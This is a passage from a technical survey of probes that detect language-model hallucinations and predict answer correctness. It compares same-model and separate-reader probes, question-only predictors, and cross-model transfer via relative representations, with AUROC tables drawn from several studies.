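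When the monitored model also writes the answers, a LoRA probe's added weights change what it writes. Without a limit on these changes, Llama-3.1-8B's score on a general knowledge test fell from 71% to 63%. A penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities prevented this drop and lowered AUROC by only 0.004. A separate reader model doesn't need the penalty because nobody uses the text it would write.

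### Five readers and five generators

Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of five models on that model's own labeled answers, then applied each probe to all five models' answers to the same 2,000 test prompts. On another model's answers, a probe's AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model score. If the same-model score is 0.89, a probe that loses this much keeps 90% to 95% of its performance above chance.

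In the grid, larger readers did better on every generator's text, and text from larger generators was harder for every reader. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model writes true statements that a small reader lacks the knowledge to confirm, so it has trouble telling them from hallucinations.

This is plausible, but the grid can't isolate the effect of the reader's size. Obeso and colleagues point out that a larger model gets more trainable weights with the same LoRA settings. The amount of training text also differed. The two Llama models, one of which was the largest reader in the grid, apparently each trained on 8,000 of their own long answers, four times as many as the other models.

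Labeling errors could also make text from large models look harder to judge. Suppose the annotator catches 81% of false entities and wrongly flags 16% of true ones, the rates measured with planted errors. If 30% of a small model's entities are false, about 31% of the entities labeled as hallucinations are actually true. If only 10% of a large model's entities are false, the share is about 64%. Even a perfect detector would get a lower AUROC on the large model's text, because more of its hallucination labels would be wrong. The error rates on natural text may be different, but the effect would be in the same direction.

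Obeso and colleagues also varied a probe's training text. A Mistral probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers scored within 0.02 of one trained on Mistral's own answers.

### Why a reader may do best on its own text

In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) ran a similar experiment on short answers to trivia questions. To build each detector, they inserted a few trainable vectors into the input, as if adding invented words to the prompt, and trained them together with a linear probe while keeping the model frozen. On each model's own answers, this raised AUROC from 0.77 to 0.79 for Qwen3-0.6B, from 0.76 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Qwen3-32B.

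Mrykhin and Malykh trained each detector on one model's activations for its own answers, then tested it on the same model's activations for answers by other models. They compared the three Qwen3 models with one another, and the two larger Qwen3 models with Gemma 3 12B. Each detector generally did best on answers by its own model. However, the best detector for any one model's answers was usually the one that used Qwen3-32B, the largest model. A developer checking Qwen3-8B's answers would therefore usually do better with Qwen3-32B's activations than with Qwen3-8B's own.

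The first pattern suggests that a model's activations hold something extra about its own answers. But comparing a reader's scores on different generators' text mixes this advantage with the difficulty of the text, and comparing different readers on the same text mixes it with the readers' strength. Consider two hypothetical models, with A the larger:

| | Text by A | Text by B |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0.88 | 0.90 |
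| Reader B | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Reader A does 0.02 worse on its own text than on B's, while reader B does 0.04 better on its own. Averaging the two differences gives an own-text advantage of 0.01:

[(0.88 − 0.90) + (0.87 − 0.83)] / 2 = 0.01

The difficulty of A's text counts against reader A and in favor of reader B, so it cancels out. The readers' overall strength also cancels out, because each difference compares results from the same reader.

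Even this figure would not measure only the effect of access to the generator's uncertainty. Each detector was trained on its own model's answers, so it had also learned that model's phrasing and typical mistakes. Results from the Mistral probe trained on Llama's text suggest that learning these patterns helps little with long answers, but it could help more with trivia answers of a few words.

A new reader also needs its own choice of layer. Mrykhin and Malykh found that the best layer usually lies between the middle and the end of the network, and that its distance from the end is more stable than its relative depth. For detectors that run after the answer is complete, the median best layer was 19 of 28 in the smallest Qwen3 model, 25 of 36 in the middle one and 57 of 64 in the largest. These layers are 68% to 89% of the way through the network, but all are 7 to 11 layers from the end.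 Distance from the end is still only a rough guide, because its median was 15 layers for trivia, 9 for math problems and 3 for medical questions. The task therefore mattered at least as much as the size of the model.

### Mistakes that the generator repeats

A second model should be most useful when the generator is confidently wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared a model's main answer to a question with 15 more sampled answers. They called a wrong main answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error if they varied. In larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, inconsistent errors were much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

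As expected, semantic entropy missed these consistent mistakes. Across four generators and two question sets, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Small nonlinear probes on the generator's own activations, trained and tested on the same type of question, averaged 0.91 on inconsistent errors and 0.81 on self-consistent ones. The generator's activations therefore contain some sign of an error even when its answers never vary.

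Tan and colleagues then had a second model read the question and answer, trained a separate probe on its activations, and combined the two scores:

combined score = (1 − λ) × generator's probe + λ × reader's probe

They chose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, on validation data. Adding the second model raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors and from 0.91 to 0.94 on inconsistent ones. The gain on self-consistent errors was twice as large, but in both cases the second model closed roughly 30% of the gap to a perfect score. It therefore seems to help detect errors in general, rather than self-consistent ones in particular.

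In a comparison of four readers on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, the probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Reader | Reader's probe alone | Both probes combined | Weight on the reader (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

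The two small readers scored within about 0.01 of the generator's own probe, even though they were smaller than the generator. The two large readers beat the generator's probe by 0.04 to 0.05. With Qwen2.5-72B as the reader, the best weight was 1, so the generator's activations added nothing. These results cover only one generator and one set of questions, but they agree with Mrykhin and Malykh's trivia results, where a larger reader usually did better than the model that wrote the answer.

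A likely reason is that different models are confidently wrong about different things. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated Qwen2.5-14B's error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made self-consistent errors. On the rest, Llama may have answered correctly, given inconsistent answers, or made a different mistake. Even so, a reader model that doesn't share the generator's error has a chance of detecting it.

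### When the source text supplies the facts

The reader model's knowledge of the world should matter less when the task is to check whether an answer agrees with a supplied document. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of hallucination with news articles and short stories. They gave a frozen reader model (the "observer") a text followed by a closing sentence, and trained a linear probe on its activation at the final full stop. In their story dataset, ContraTales, false endings contradict something stated earlier, such as when a bald man goes for a haircut.

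The scores are F1, which combines the share of flagged sentences that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated sentences that the detector flags. With Gemma-2-9B as the reader, the probe scored 0.97 and 0.99 on the two news datasets and 0.75 on the stories. If half of the endings are false, a detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67, so 0.75 is a modest result. With a larger reader, the best score across layers on the stories rose from 0.70 (Gemma-2-9B) to 0.84 (Gemma-2-27B). The stories contain all the specific facts, but the reader still has to draw inferences from them, such as that a bald man doesn't need a haircut.

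The near-perfect news results probably overstate how well the probe would detect natural errors. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the false sentences with instructions to include a made-up detail and the true ones with different instructions, so the two sets may differ in style as well as accuracy. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that such artifacts could inflate the scores. Measures of word overlap scored about 15 points lower than the probe on news, so shared vocabulary alone doesn't explain the probe's success.

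The probe may also be detecting repetition. When O'Neill and colleagues ran it on a million passages of unrelated text, it gave its lowest scores, which indicate faithful text, to repetitive passages. They also added the probe's direction to Gemma-2-2B's activations while the model summarized news articles. A strong push toward "hallucinated" produced hallucinations in 86% of summaries and repetition in fewer than 5%. An equally strong push the other way reduced hallucinations to 35%, but made 84% of the summaries repetitive. A faithful sentence usually restates something in the source, so a direction that separates repetition from new material would do well on this task without representing whether a statement is supported.

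O'Neill and colleagues describe the direction as transferable, and a probe trained on one news dataset worked well on the other. However, they trained a new probe for each reader model, so they did not transfer the direction between models. Each dataset also had only one generator, GPT-4.1-mini for news and o4-mini for the story endings. Their design can be applied to any generator, but they did not test whether a probe trained on one generator's sentences works on another's.

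Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) ran that test in *Grounding Probes*, using natural errors and human labels. Their data came from RAGTruth, which contains answers, summaries and descriptions that six models wrote from supplied documents, with unsupported passages marked by people. The reader model processes the document, question and response, and a linear probe reads the average of its activations across all the response's tokens. Averaging beat reading any single token by at least 0.07 in AUROC. The best layers were just past the middle of each network, earlier than most of those Mrykhin and Malykh found for short answers, although the search did not cover the first half of the network.

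The results below come from one probe on Qwen2.5-14B. The text-only baseline is a smaller language model that Kovács and Recski had earlier fine-tuned to mark unsupported passages.

| Generator | Responses with unsupported content | Probe's AUROC | Text-only baseline's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 | 0.767 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.824 | 0.731 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.865 | 0.873 |
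| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.916 | 0.885 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.886 | 0.882 |

The probe's AUROC averaged 0.857 across the six generators, compared with 0.826 for the baseline. A good text classifier can therefore achieve most of the probe's performance, and the reader's activations add a little more. When Rathmayr and colleagues pooled all the responses, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.894. The pooled figure is higher partly because a detector can raise it by giving GPT-4's responses low scores and Mistral's high ones, even if it can't tell GPT-4's good responses from its bad ones.

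All six generators also appear in the probe's training data, so Rathmayr and colleagues retrained the probe with one generator left out at a time. On average this made almost no difference. The six models had responded to the same documents, so a held-out generator's test documents could still appear in training with other models' responses. When the researchers also removed those documents from training, AUROC changed by an average of −0.003, with a range of −0.018 to +0.013 across generators. The probe apparently works about as well on a new generator as on one it was trained on, at least among these six models from 2023.

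Model size mattered less here than in Obeso and colleagues' grid. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter reader with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the pooled AUROC only from 0.879 to 0.894. Text from larger generators was not consistently harder either, since the probe did better on Llama-2-70B's responses than on Llama-2-7B's. A smaller effect would be expected if size helps mainly by giving the reader more knowledge, because here the document supplies the facts. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two studies used different models, labels and kinds of probe.

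At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the probe's F1 was 0.76 on the pooled responses but only about 0.40 on those by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Much of this drop arises because these two models rarely hallucinate. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated responses and wrongly flags 20% of the others. If half of the responses are hallucinated, its F1 is 0.80. GPT-4 had 42 hallucinated responses out of 450, so the same detector would catch about 34 of them and wrongly flag about 82 others, for an F1 of 0.43. A probe applied to a more reliable generator may need a higher cut-off even if it ranks responses just as well.

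### The reader's knowledge and the generator's uncertainty

When a model rereads its own answer after the same prompt, it computes essentially the same activations as it did while writing. A same-model probe can therefore use any information those activations contain about the model's uncertainty, whereas a separate reader model has only the text. The difference in performance between the two gives a rough idea of how much the generator's internal state adds. This difference was small in the grid of Obeso and colleagues, and in the comparison by Tan and colleagues, a large enough reader outperformed the same-model probe.

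The reader's knowledge is the simplest explanation for these results. A reader that has learned that Australia's capital is Canberra can reject "Sydney" whether the generator was guessing or sure. It would also accept a lucky guess of "Canberra," which a perfect detector of the generator's uncertainty would flag. The news sentences of O'Neill and colleagues show that detection doesn't require the generator to be uncertain. GPT-4.1-mini invented details on instruction, so it had no reason to be unsure whether they were in the article, but the readers' activations still separated the false sentences from the true ones.

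A detector could also succeed without information about the correct answer, by picking out questions that language models tend to get wrong. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) found that models of similar size either both answer correctly or both fail on about 75% to 80% of questions. One model's activations can therefore often predict another's errors before any answer exists. This could explain the success of trivia detectors more easily than that of detectors for long answers, which have to separate true and false entities within a single response.

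Obeso and colleagues conclude that their probes mostly capture model-agnostic features of factuality. The Mistral probe trained on Llama's answers is good evidence for this. It could learn only from Mistral's internal states while processing Llama's text, yet it detected hallucinations in Mistral's own answers nearly as well as a probe trained on those answers. It should have done considerably worse if the main signal were a model's uncertainty about its own words.

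A reader's activations may contain information about hallucinations that is missing from its answers. Obeso and colleagues asked the two Llama models whether sentences in their own long answers contained hallucinations. The replies had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.68, and fine-tuning the models for the task helped only slightly. Rathmayr and colleagues asked their four readers whether any part of a response lacked support in the document. The replies scored 0.42 to 0.73, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for probes on the same models. Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one prompt, and a better one might narrow the gap. Still, a developer who already has a reader and some labeled answers would probably detect hallucinations better with a probe than by asking the reader.

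Here, "model-agnostic" means that a probe can be applied to text from any model, not that it can be applied to any model's activations. Two reader models may both encode that Sydney is not the capital of Australia but do so in unrelated directions, like models A and B in the two-coordinate example. Rathmayr and colleagues expect a probe trained on one reader model to fail on another because the models' activation spaces are not aligned, but they did not test this.

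## Predicting from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly

A predictor that sees only the question must estimate whether a particular model will answer correctly, because it has no answer to check against its own knowledge. This makes question-only prediction the clearest case of an uncertainty probe. It also lets a system send questions the model will probably get wrong to a stronger model or a search engine before generating an answer.

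### Training a model to predict what it knows

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic's language models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and counted the correct ones. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know." They added a small output layer to the model and trained both together, so the predictor is not strictly a probe on a fixed model, although it serves the same purpose.

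The largest predictor, with 52 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. Its scores also changed with context. The model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. P(IK) rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although the training data had included no such articles.

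An article containing the answer makes a question easier for any model. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor might have learned how hard a question is in general, rather than whether the particular model knows the answer.

### Why shared difficulty looks like transfer

Suppose that models A and B answer the same 100 questions. Each fails on 30, and they share 24 of those failures.

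| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 64 | 6 |
| A wrong | 6 | 24 |

Suppose a detector flags only the 24 questions that both models fail, perhaps because they mention obscure people. Its AUROC is 0.90 for both model A and model B. If someone had built it on A and then applied it to B, it would seem to transfer perfectly, even though it contains no information about either model's confidence.

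The detector gives the same score to all 12 questions that only one model answers correctly, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. A probe that tracked each model's own knowledge would flag six of these questions when applied to A's activations and the other six when applied to B's, and its AUROC would be 1 on both models.

The same reasoning applies to any score that depends only on the question. On questions that only one model answers correctly, A is right exactly when B is wrong, so the score's AUROCs for the two models add up to 1 and always average 0.5. If obscure names predict A's errors with an AUROC of 0.6, they predict B's with 0.4. An average above 0.5 requires predictions that differ between the models.

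A classifier that sees only the question's text could still make such predictions. If model A's training data included little history, the classifier could learn from A's past results that A does badly on history questions. A convincing test therefore evaluates the probe on questions where the models differ and compares it with a text-only baseline trained on the same labels.

Kadavath and colleagues ran the first part of this test on two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. They trained the "curated" model on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and the "web" model on one copy of that dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The table shows the average P(IK) on trivia questions that only one of the models answered correctly.

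| Predictor | 650 questions only the curated model got right | 826 questions only the web model got right |
|---|---|---|
| Curated model's P(IK) | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Web model's P(IK) | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher scores to the questions it could answer itself. General difficulty can't explain this, because it would make both predictors favor the same group of questions. However, the differences were only 0.055 and 0.068, so most of what P(IK) measured was probably common to both models.

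The differences could also come from each predictor's training labels rather than from anything inside the model. Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained each model to predict the other's knowledge as well as its own. Predictors of the curated model's results had an AUROC of 0.863 whichever model they were trained from. For the web model's results, the AUROC was 0.872 starting from the web model and 0.846 starting from the curated model. The own-model advantage averaged only 0.013, and they found a similar pattern on the questions where the two models differed.

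### Moving a question probe to a new model

In *FacLens*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) developed a question-only probe that leaves the language model unchanged, and tried to move it between models without collecting new labels. The probe reads the activation at the last token of the question, halfway up the network. A small three-layer neural network condenses this activation into a set of features, and a linear classifier uses them to estimate the probability that the answer will be wrong. To create the labels, they had each model answer the questions and checked whether the response contained an accepted answer. They estimated from a manual check that 97% of the labels were right.

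The questions come from PopQA and Entity Questions, which use templates to ask about people, places and other entities, and from Natural Questions, which contains real search queries. The table gives the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on the same model. For PopQA, it also shows how well the relevant Wikipedia page's view count predicts errors on its own.

| Model | PopQA | Entity Questions | Natural Questions | PopQA, page views only |
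|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.887 | 0.856 | 0.695 | 0.790 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.865 | 0.850 | 0.689 | 0.759 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.874 | 0.854 | 0.714 | 0.776 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.903 | 0.864 | 0.716 | 0.679 |

The small probe outperformed Kadavath and colleagues' method of fine-tuning the entire model in 10 of the 12 cases. Its scores on Natural Questions were weaker, perhaps partly because only about 250 of those questions were available for training. In a trial, 22 volunteers tested the probe on 680 questions of their own. They rated 71% of its predictions correct and 19% incorrect, and the probe was unsure about the rest. Its mistakes were often on questions about recurring events, such as who won the Turing Award in a given year.

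The page views measure only difficulty and are identical for every model. On PopQA, predicting from them gives 71% to 75% of the probe's above-chance performance for the three larger models, but only 44% for the small Qwen model. A probe could therefore do well on several models by detecting little more than how famous an entity is.

Wang and colleagues argue that different models encode the likelihood of an error in similar ways. Their main evidence is a probe trained on the pooled activations and labels of all four models, which did about as well on each model as that model's own probe. They reason that if the models followed conflicting rules, the pooled probe should do noticeably worse on at least one of them.

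That inference works only if different models produce similar activations. At any activation x, the ideal pooled probe predicts

P(error | x) = Σ βᵢ(x) Pᵢ(error | x)

where Pᵢ is the rule for model i and βᵢ(x) is the share of the activations at x that come from that model. If only one model produces activations in that region, its share is 1 and the pooled probe can simply use that model's rule, however different the other rules are.

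In the earlier example with two coordinates, model A's true statements lie at (1, 0) and its false ones at (−1, 0), while model B's lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A pooled probe with w = (1, 1) scores every true statement 1 and every false one −1, so it classifies every statement correctly even though the two models' truth directions are perpendicular. The success of a pooled probe is therefore weak evidence that models share a representation.

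When Wang and colleagues applied a probe from one model directly to another, the results were unsatisfactory, as one would expect if the models use different coordinates. They then adapted the probe using the new model's activations but not its labels. They ran the same questions through both models and trained the probe to minimize

loss = prediction error on the source model + |m(source) − m(target)|²

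Here m is the average of the features that the probe's small network computes from a model's activations. The first term keeps the features useful for predicting the source model's errors, and the second brings the two models' average features closer together. The second term uses the simplest form of maximum mean discrepancy. Wang and colleagues also tried a form that compares the distributions in more detail, but the simple one tended to work better.

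The probe trained on small batches of questions. Using the same questions for both models in each batch mattered, since the averages could otherwise differ just because one model got harder questions. When the models had different widths, an extra linear layer converted the target's activations to the source's width. The adapted probes worked well on the new models, especially when the two models were similar in size.

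Adapting a probe this way could save a developer a lot of labeling. It is less clear what the adapted probe detects, because all of its labels describe the source model's errors. Wang and colleagues did not separately score the questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, so much of the probe's success could come from questions that are hard for both models. A useful baseline would be to run each question through the source model and use the source probe's score to predict whether the target will answer correctly. If that worked equally well, the target's activations would add nothing to the prediction.

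### Predicting another model's errors

A different approach is to train one model on a record of which questions another model answered correctly. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, using estimators that take both a question and the model's answer as input. They fine-tuned models with LoRA on about 20,000 graded answers and tested them on open-ended exam questions from 57 subjects. Mistral 7B was better than LLaMA-2 7B at predicting whether LLaMA-2 7B's answers were correct.

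In one experiment, they replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original labels, so the estimator could learn only which kinds of questions the model tended to get wrong. It did about as well as a probe on the frozen model's activations, but much worse than an estimator trained on the real answers. Classifiers using general-purpose sentence embeddings, which summarize a text's meaning as a vector, also matched that probe. Much of the probe's performance may therefore have come from recognizing difficult subjects.

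Kapoor and colleagues conclude that these uncertainty estimates are probably not specific to the model. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with predictors that saw only the question. They fine-tuned each model to predict its own results and another model's on multiple-choice exam questions. The table shows AUROCs for three pairs of models, and its last column averages each pair's two own-model differences, as in the earlier calculation of the own-text advantage.

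| Models X and Y | X predicts X | Y predicts X | X predicts Y | Y predicts Y | Own-model advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.747 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 0.730 | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.728 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.714 | 0.756 | 0.005 |

The advantages are all positive but tiny, and with about 3,500 test questions they could easily be due to chance. A single predictor trained on the records of eight models was about 2 percentage points more accurate than predictors each trained on one model's records. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the same questions being hard for different models.

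Test questions can also reveal their difficulty for reasons unrelated to a model's confidence. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) gives several examples. A model can get two-option questions right half the time by guessing. Some datasets list only one acceptable answer where several are correct, such as "physics" for Daniel Bernoulli's field, so other correct answers count as errors. Llama-3-8B also did very well on some subjects in one dataset and very badly on others, so a predictor could score well just by identifying the subject.

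Seo and colleagues propose subtracting from a method's performance whatever a predictor can achieve from the question alone. By this measure, they find that existing methods rely heavily on shortcuts from the question. The subtraction is strict because it also removes real differences between models in particular subjects. For example, it removes Llama's weakness in history, because a predictor can use that weakness from the question's wording alone.

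### Scoring only the questions where models differ

Kapoor and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both tested on all questions, including the many on which the models agreed. In the example with 100 questions, the models agree on 88, so even a large own-model advantage on the other 12 would barely change the overall score.

Ashuach and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B would each answer a question correctly. For each model, they trained probes on its own activations on the question, on the other models' activations, and on an embedding model's representation of the text. They trained on all the questions but also scored the probes separately on those that only one of the two models being compared answered correctly. Training on those questions alone would have let a probe succeed by detecting whether the other model would answer correctly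 and predicting the opposite.

Across all questions, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its errors better than another model's activations did. Gemma's activations were often the best predictor of other models' errors too. But on questions where the models differed, a probe trained on the model's own activations did significantly better in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. This advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew toward the later ones, which is consistent with a signal that appears as the model retrieves a fact. Ashuach and colleagues found no such advantage on math problems.

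This is the best evidence that question activations contain some information specific to the model, but the effect is small. When the test included the larger Qwen3-32B as a competing predictor, the three original models' own probes led by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. The reported figures imply that these probes scored about 0.50 to 0.57 on the questions where models differed, or about 0.53 to 0.59 at the best layer, compared with roughly 0.75 to 0.80 on all questions. Ashuach and colleagues expected lower scores on the questions where models differed, since models probably disagree most at the edge of their knowledge.

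The test also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. Suppose Llama's activations indicate whether Llama will answer correctly. If a probe is trained on these activations to predict Qwen's correctness on all questions, it will rely on this signal, because the two models are usually right or wrong on the same questions. But where they differ, Qwen is right exactly when Llama is wrong, so the signal pushes the probe toward the wrong prediction. Qwen's own probe could therefore score higher even if Qwen's activations contained nothing specific to Qwen. The result would still show that one of the models has a signal of its own, but the size of the gap overstates how much a model's own activations help.

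Ashuach and colleagues also removed everything except names and nouns from each question, ran the remaining words through the model, and trained new probes on the activations. On the three factual datasets, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original above-chance performance on all questions. Like the page-view results on PopQA, this suggests that the familiarity of the people and things in a question is a major part of the signal.

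Both Ashuach et al. and Kadavath et al. trained each predictor on the results of the model whose errors it had to predict. Their experiments show that a weak model-specific signal exists, but they did not test whether a probe trained to detect it in one model could also detect it in another.

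## Moving a fixed probe between unrelated models by measuring distances to shared examples

Copying a probe's weights into an unrelated model fails even when the two models have the same shape. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a probe trained on one can run on the other unchanged. When Bakker and Louizos tried this on multiple-choice trivia, the AUROC averaged 0.48 and ranged from 0.20 to 0.70. Some results also changed a lot from one training run to the next. We would expect such erratic results if the copied direction had no fixed relation to the correct direction in the new model.

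*CHORD* (2026) describes a similar failure among Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-8B, whose activations also have equal widths. Three standard detectors, including semantic entropy probes and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, worked well on the model they were trained on but performed close to chance on the other two.

### Angles instead of coordinates

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) observed in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* that separately trained networks often arrange the same examples in nearly the same pattern, but rotated differently in each network. To work around this, they described each example by a list of its similarities to a fixed set of anchor examples, which they call a relative representation.

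The earlier example, in which model B's activations are model A's rotated by a quarter turn, shows why this helps. Suppose anchor texts P and Q lie at (1, 1) and (−1, 1) in model A. The rotation puts them at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in model B.

| Statement | Activation in A | Activation in B | Angle to P in both models | Angle to Q in both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 45° | 135° |
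| False | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 135° | 45° |

The two models have different coordinates but the same angles. A probe that subtracts the angle to P from the angle to Q scores true statements 90 and false ones −90 in both models. The models can also differ in width, because each produces one angle per anchor.

Angles also stay the same if a model's activations are all mirrored, or all stretched by the same factor, but not if they all shift by the same amount. Suppose we add (0, 3) to every activation in model B. True statements now lie at (0, 4) and false ones at (0, 2). Both point in the same direction, so they make the same angle with any anchor, and a probe on the angles has an AUROC of 0.5. A probe on the raw coordinates could still separate true from false perfectly. Moschella and colleagues acknowledge that shifts break the method, and rely on the normalization inside neural networks to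 keep activations roughly centered.

Their own tests on text classification were encouraging. They trained a classifier on one language model's relative representations and applied it to another's, using two versions of BERT and two similar models. On a dataset of question types, the F1 score was 0.76, compared with 0.21 with raw coordinates and 0.88 when the classifier was tested on its original model.

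Results for newer kinds of language model are less reassuring. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, took a sentence's relative representation in one model and looked for the most similar one in another model. With random anchors and ordinary angles, the closest match was the same sentence less than 2% of the time for 11 of 12 pairings of GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Gemma 3 1B. They then learned better anchors and replaced the angle with

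similarity(x, a) = (x − μ)·Σ⁻¹(a − μ)

where μ is the average activation in that model and Σ is the covariance matrix. Subtracting μ removes any shift, and Σ⁻¹ evens out directions in which activations vary more than in others. The closest match was then correct 82% to 96% of the time.

Ordinary angles therefore seem to discard or distort much of what two language models have in common. A probe could still work, because it needs only one weighted sum of the angles to rank cases roughly correctly, whereas finding one sentence among many similar ones requires the whole list of angles to match closely.

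### Building the probe and choosing a source

Bakker and Louizos used relative representations to predict how language models behave. They draw 300 anchors at random from a task's training examples (600 for safety tasks) and run the same anchors through every model. For each anchor, they take the activation at the end of the prompt in every layer and join these into one long vector, g. For Llama-3.1-8B, g has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. They build the same kind of vector for each new input x and compute its angle to each anchor a:

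angle(x, a) = arccos[ g(x)·g(a) / (|g(x)| |g(a)|) ]

This reduces the 131,072 numbers to 300 angles. Any other model also gives 300 angles, in the same order. The probe is a logistic regression on the angles, trained with labels from the source model. A developer can use it on a target model without training an adapter. They run the anchors through the target once, with no labels, and then apply the frozen probe to the angles measured inside the target.

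Joining all the layers avoids having to match layers between models. This is mainly a convenience, because probes that read a single layer at the same relative depth in both models did about as well when Bakker and Louizos chose the depth using validation data. On most of the trivia tasks, using 100 anchors instead of 400 changed the results by no more than a point or so.

The scale of the angles can still differ between models. This barely affected linear probes, but it hurt small neural networks trained on the same angles. When Bakker and Louizos standardized the angles with the source model's averages and spreads, the networks scored 0.58 and 0.63 on target models for the two safety datasets. Standardizing with the target model's own anchors raised the scores to 0.77 and 0.78, again without labels.

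When several source models are available, a developer has to choose which model's probe to use. Suppose the target is Mistral-7B and five other models each have a trained probe. Bakker and Louizos test each probe on the validation data of the other four source models, pick the one with the highest average AUROC, and apply it to Mistral. They call this source-only calibration, although it selects a probe and does not adjust any probabilities. The procedure needs labeled data for all five source models but none for Mistral. A developer with only one source model should expect performance closer to the average over all the source probes.

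### How much performance survived

The trivia questions came from TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), SciQ (school science) and the general-knowledge part of MMLU (a large exam benchmark). Each had a version with two options and one with four. The probes read the model's activations just before it answered. Some predicted which option the model would choose, and others which option was correct.

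For the safety tasks, each model responded to prompts from the BeaverTails and Toxic-chat datasets, and a separate model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, labeled the responses safe or unsafe. The probe predicted this label from the responding model's activations. For the mathematics task, the probe used the first 128 tokens of a model's solution to a competition problem to predict whether the finished solution would be correct.

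The trivia and safety tests used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: two Llama models, three Qwen models and Mistral-7B. Some could not solve enough of the math problems, so the math test used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B, each from a different developer. The table gives AUROCs averaged over target models.

| Task | Target's own probe, raw activations | Target's own probe, angles | Average transferred probe | Selected transferred probe |
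|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, TruthfulQA (2 options) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA (4 options) | 0.855 | 0.841 | 0.735 | 0.769 |
| Correct option, MMLU (2 options) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, SciQ (2 options) | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Unsafe response, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe response, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
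| Correct solution, mathematics | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

Using angles instead of raw activations reduced performance little on any task and improved it in mathematics. The selected transferred probes kept 99.1% of the above-chance performance of the target's own angle probe when predicting the model's chosen option, 90.7% when predicting the correct option, 88.1% in mathematics and 85.0% on safety. In mathematics, the transferred probe performed as well as a probe trained on the target's raw activations with the target's own labels.

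For Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, angle probes averaged 0.94 on trivia, compared with 0.48 for copied weights. On the safety tasks, transfer was only slightly better within a model family than between families, averaging 0.849 versus 0.808.

The 90.7% figure combines very different results across datasets. The selected probes kept about 99% to 100% on MMLU and SciQ, but only 79% on TruthfulQA with four options and 59% with two.

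### When every model has the same label

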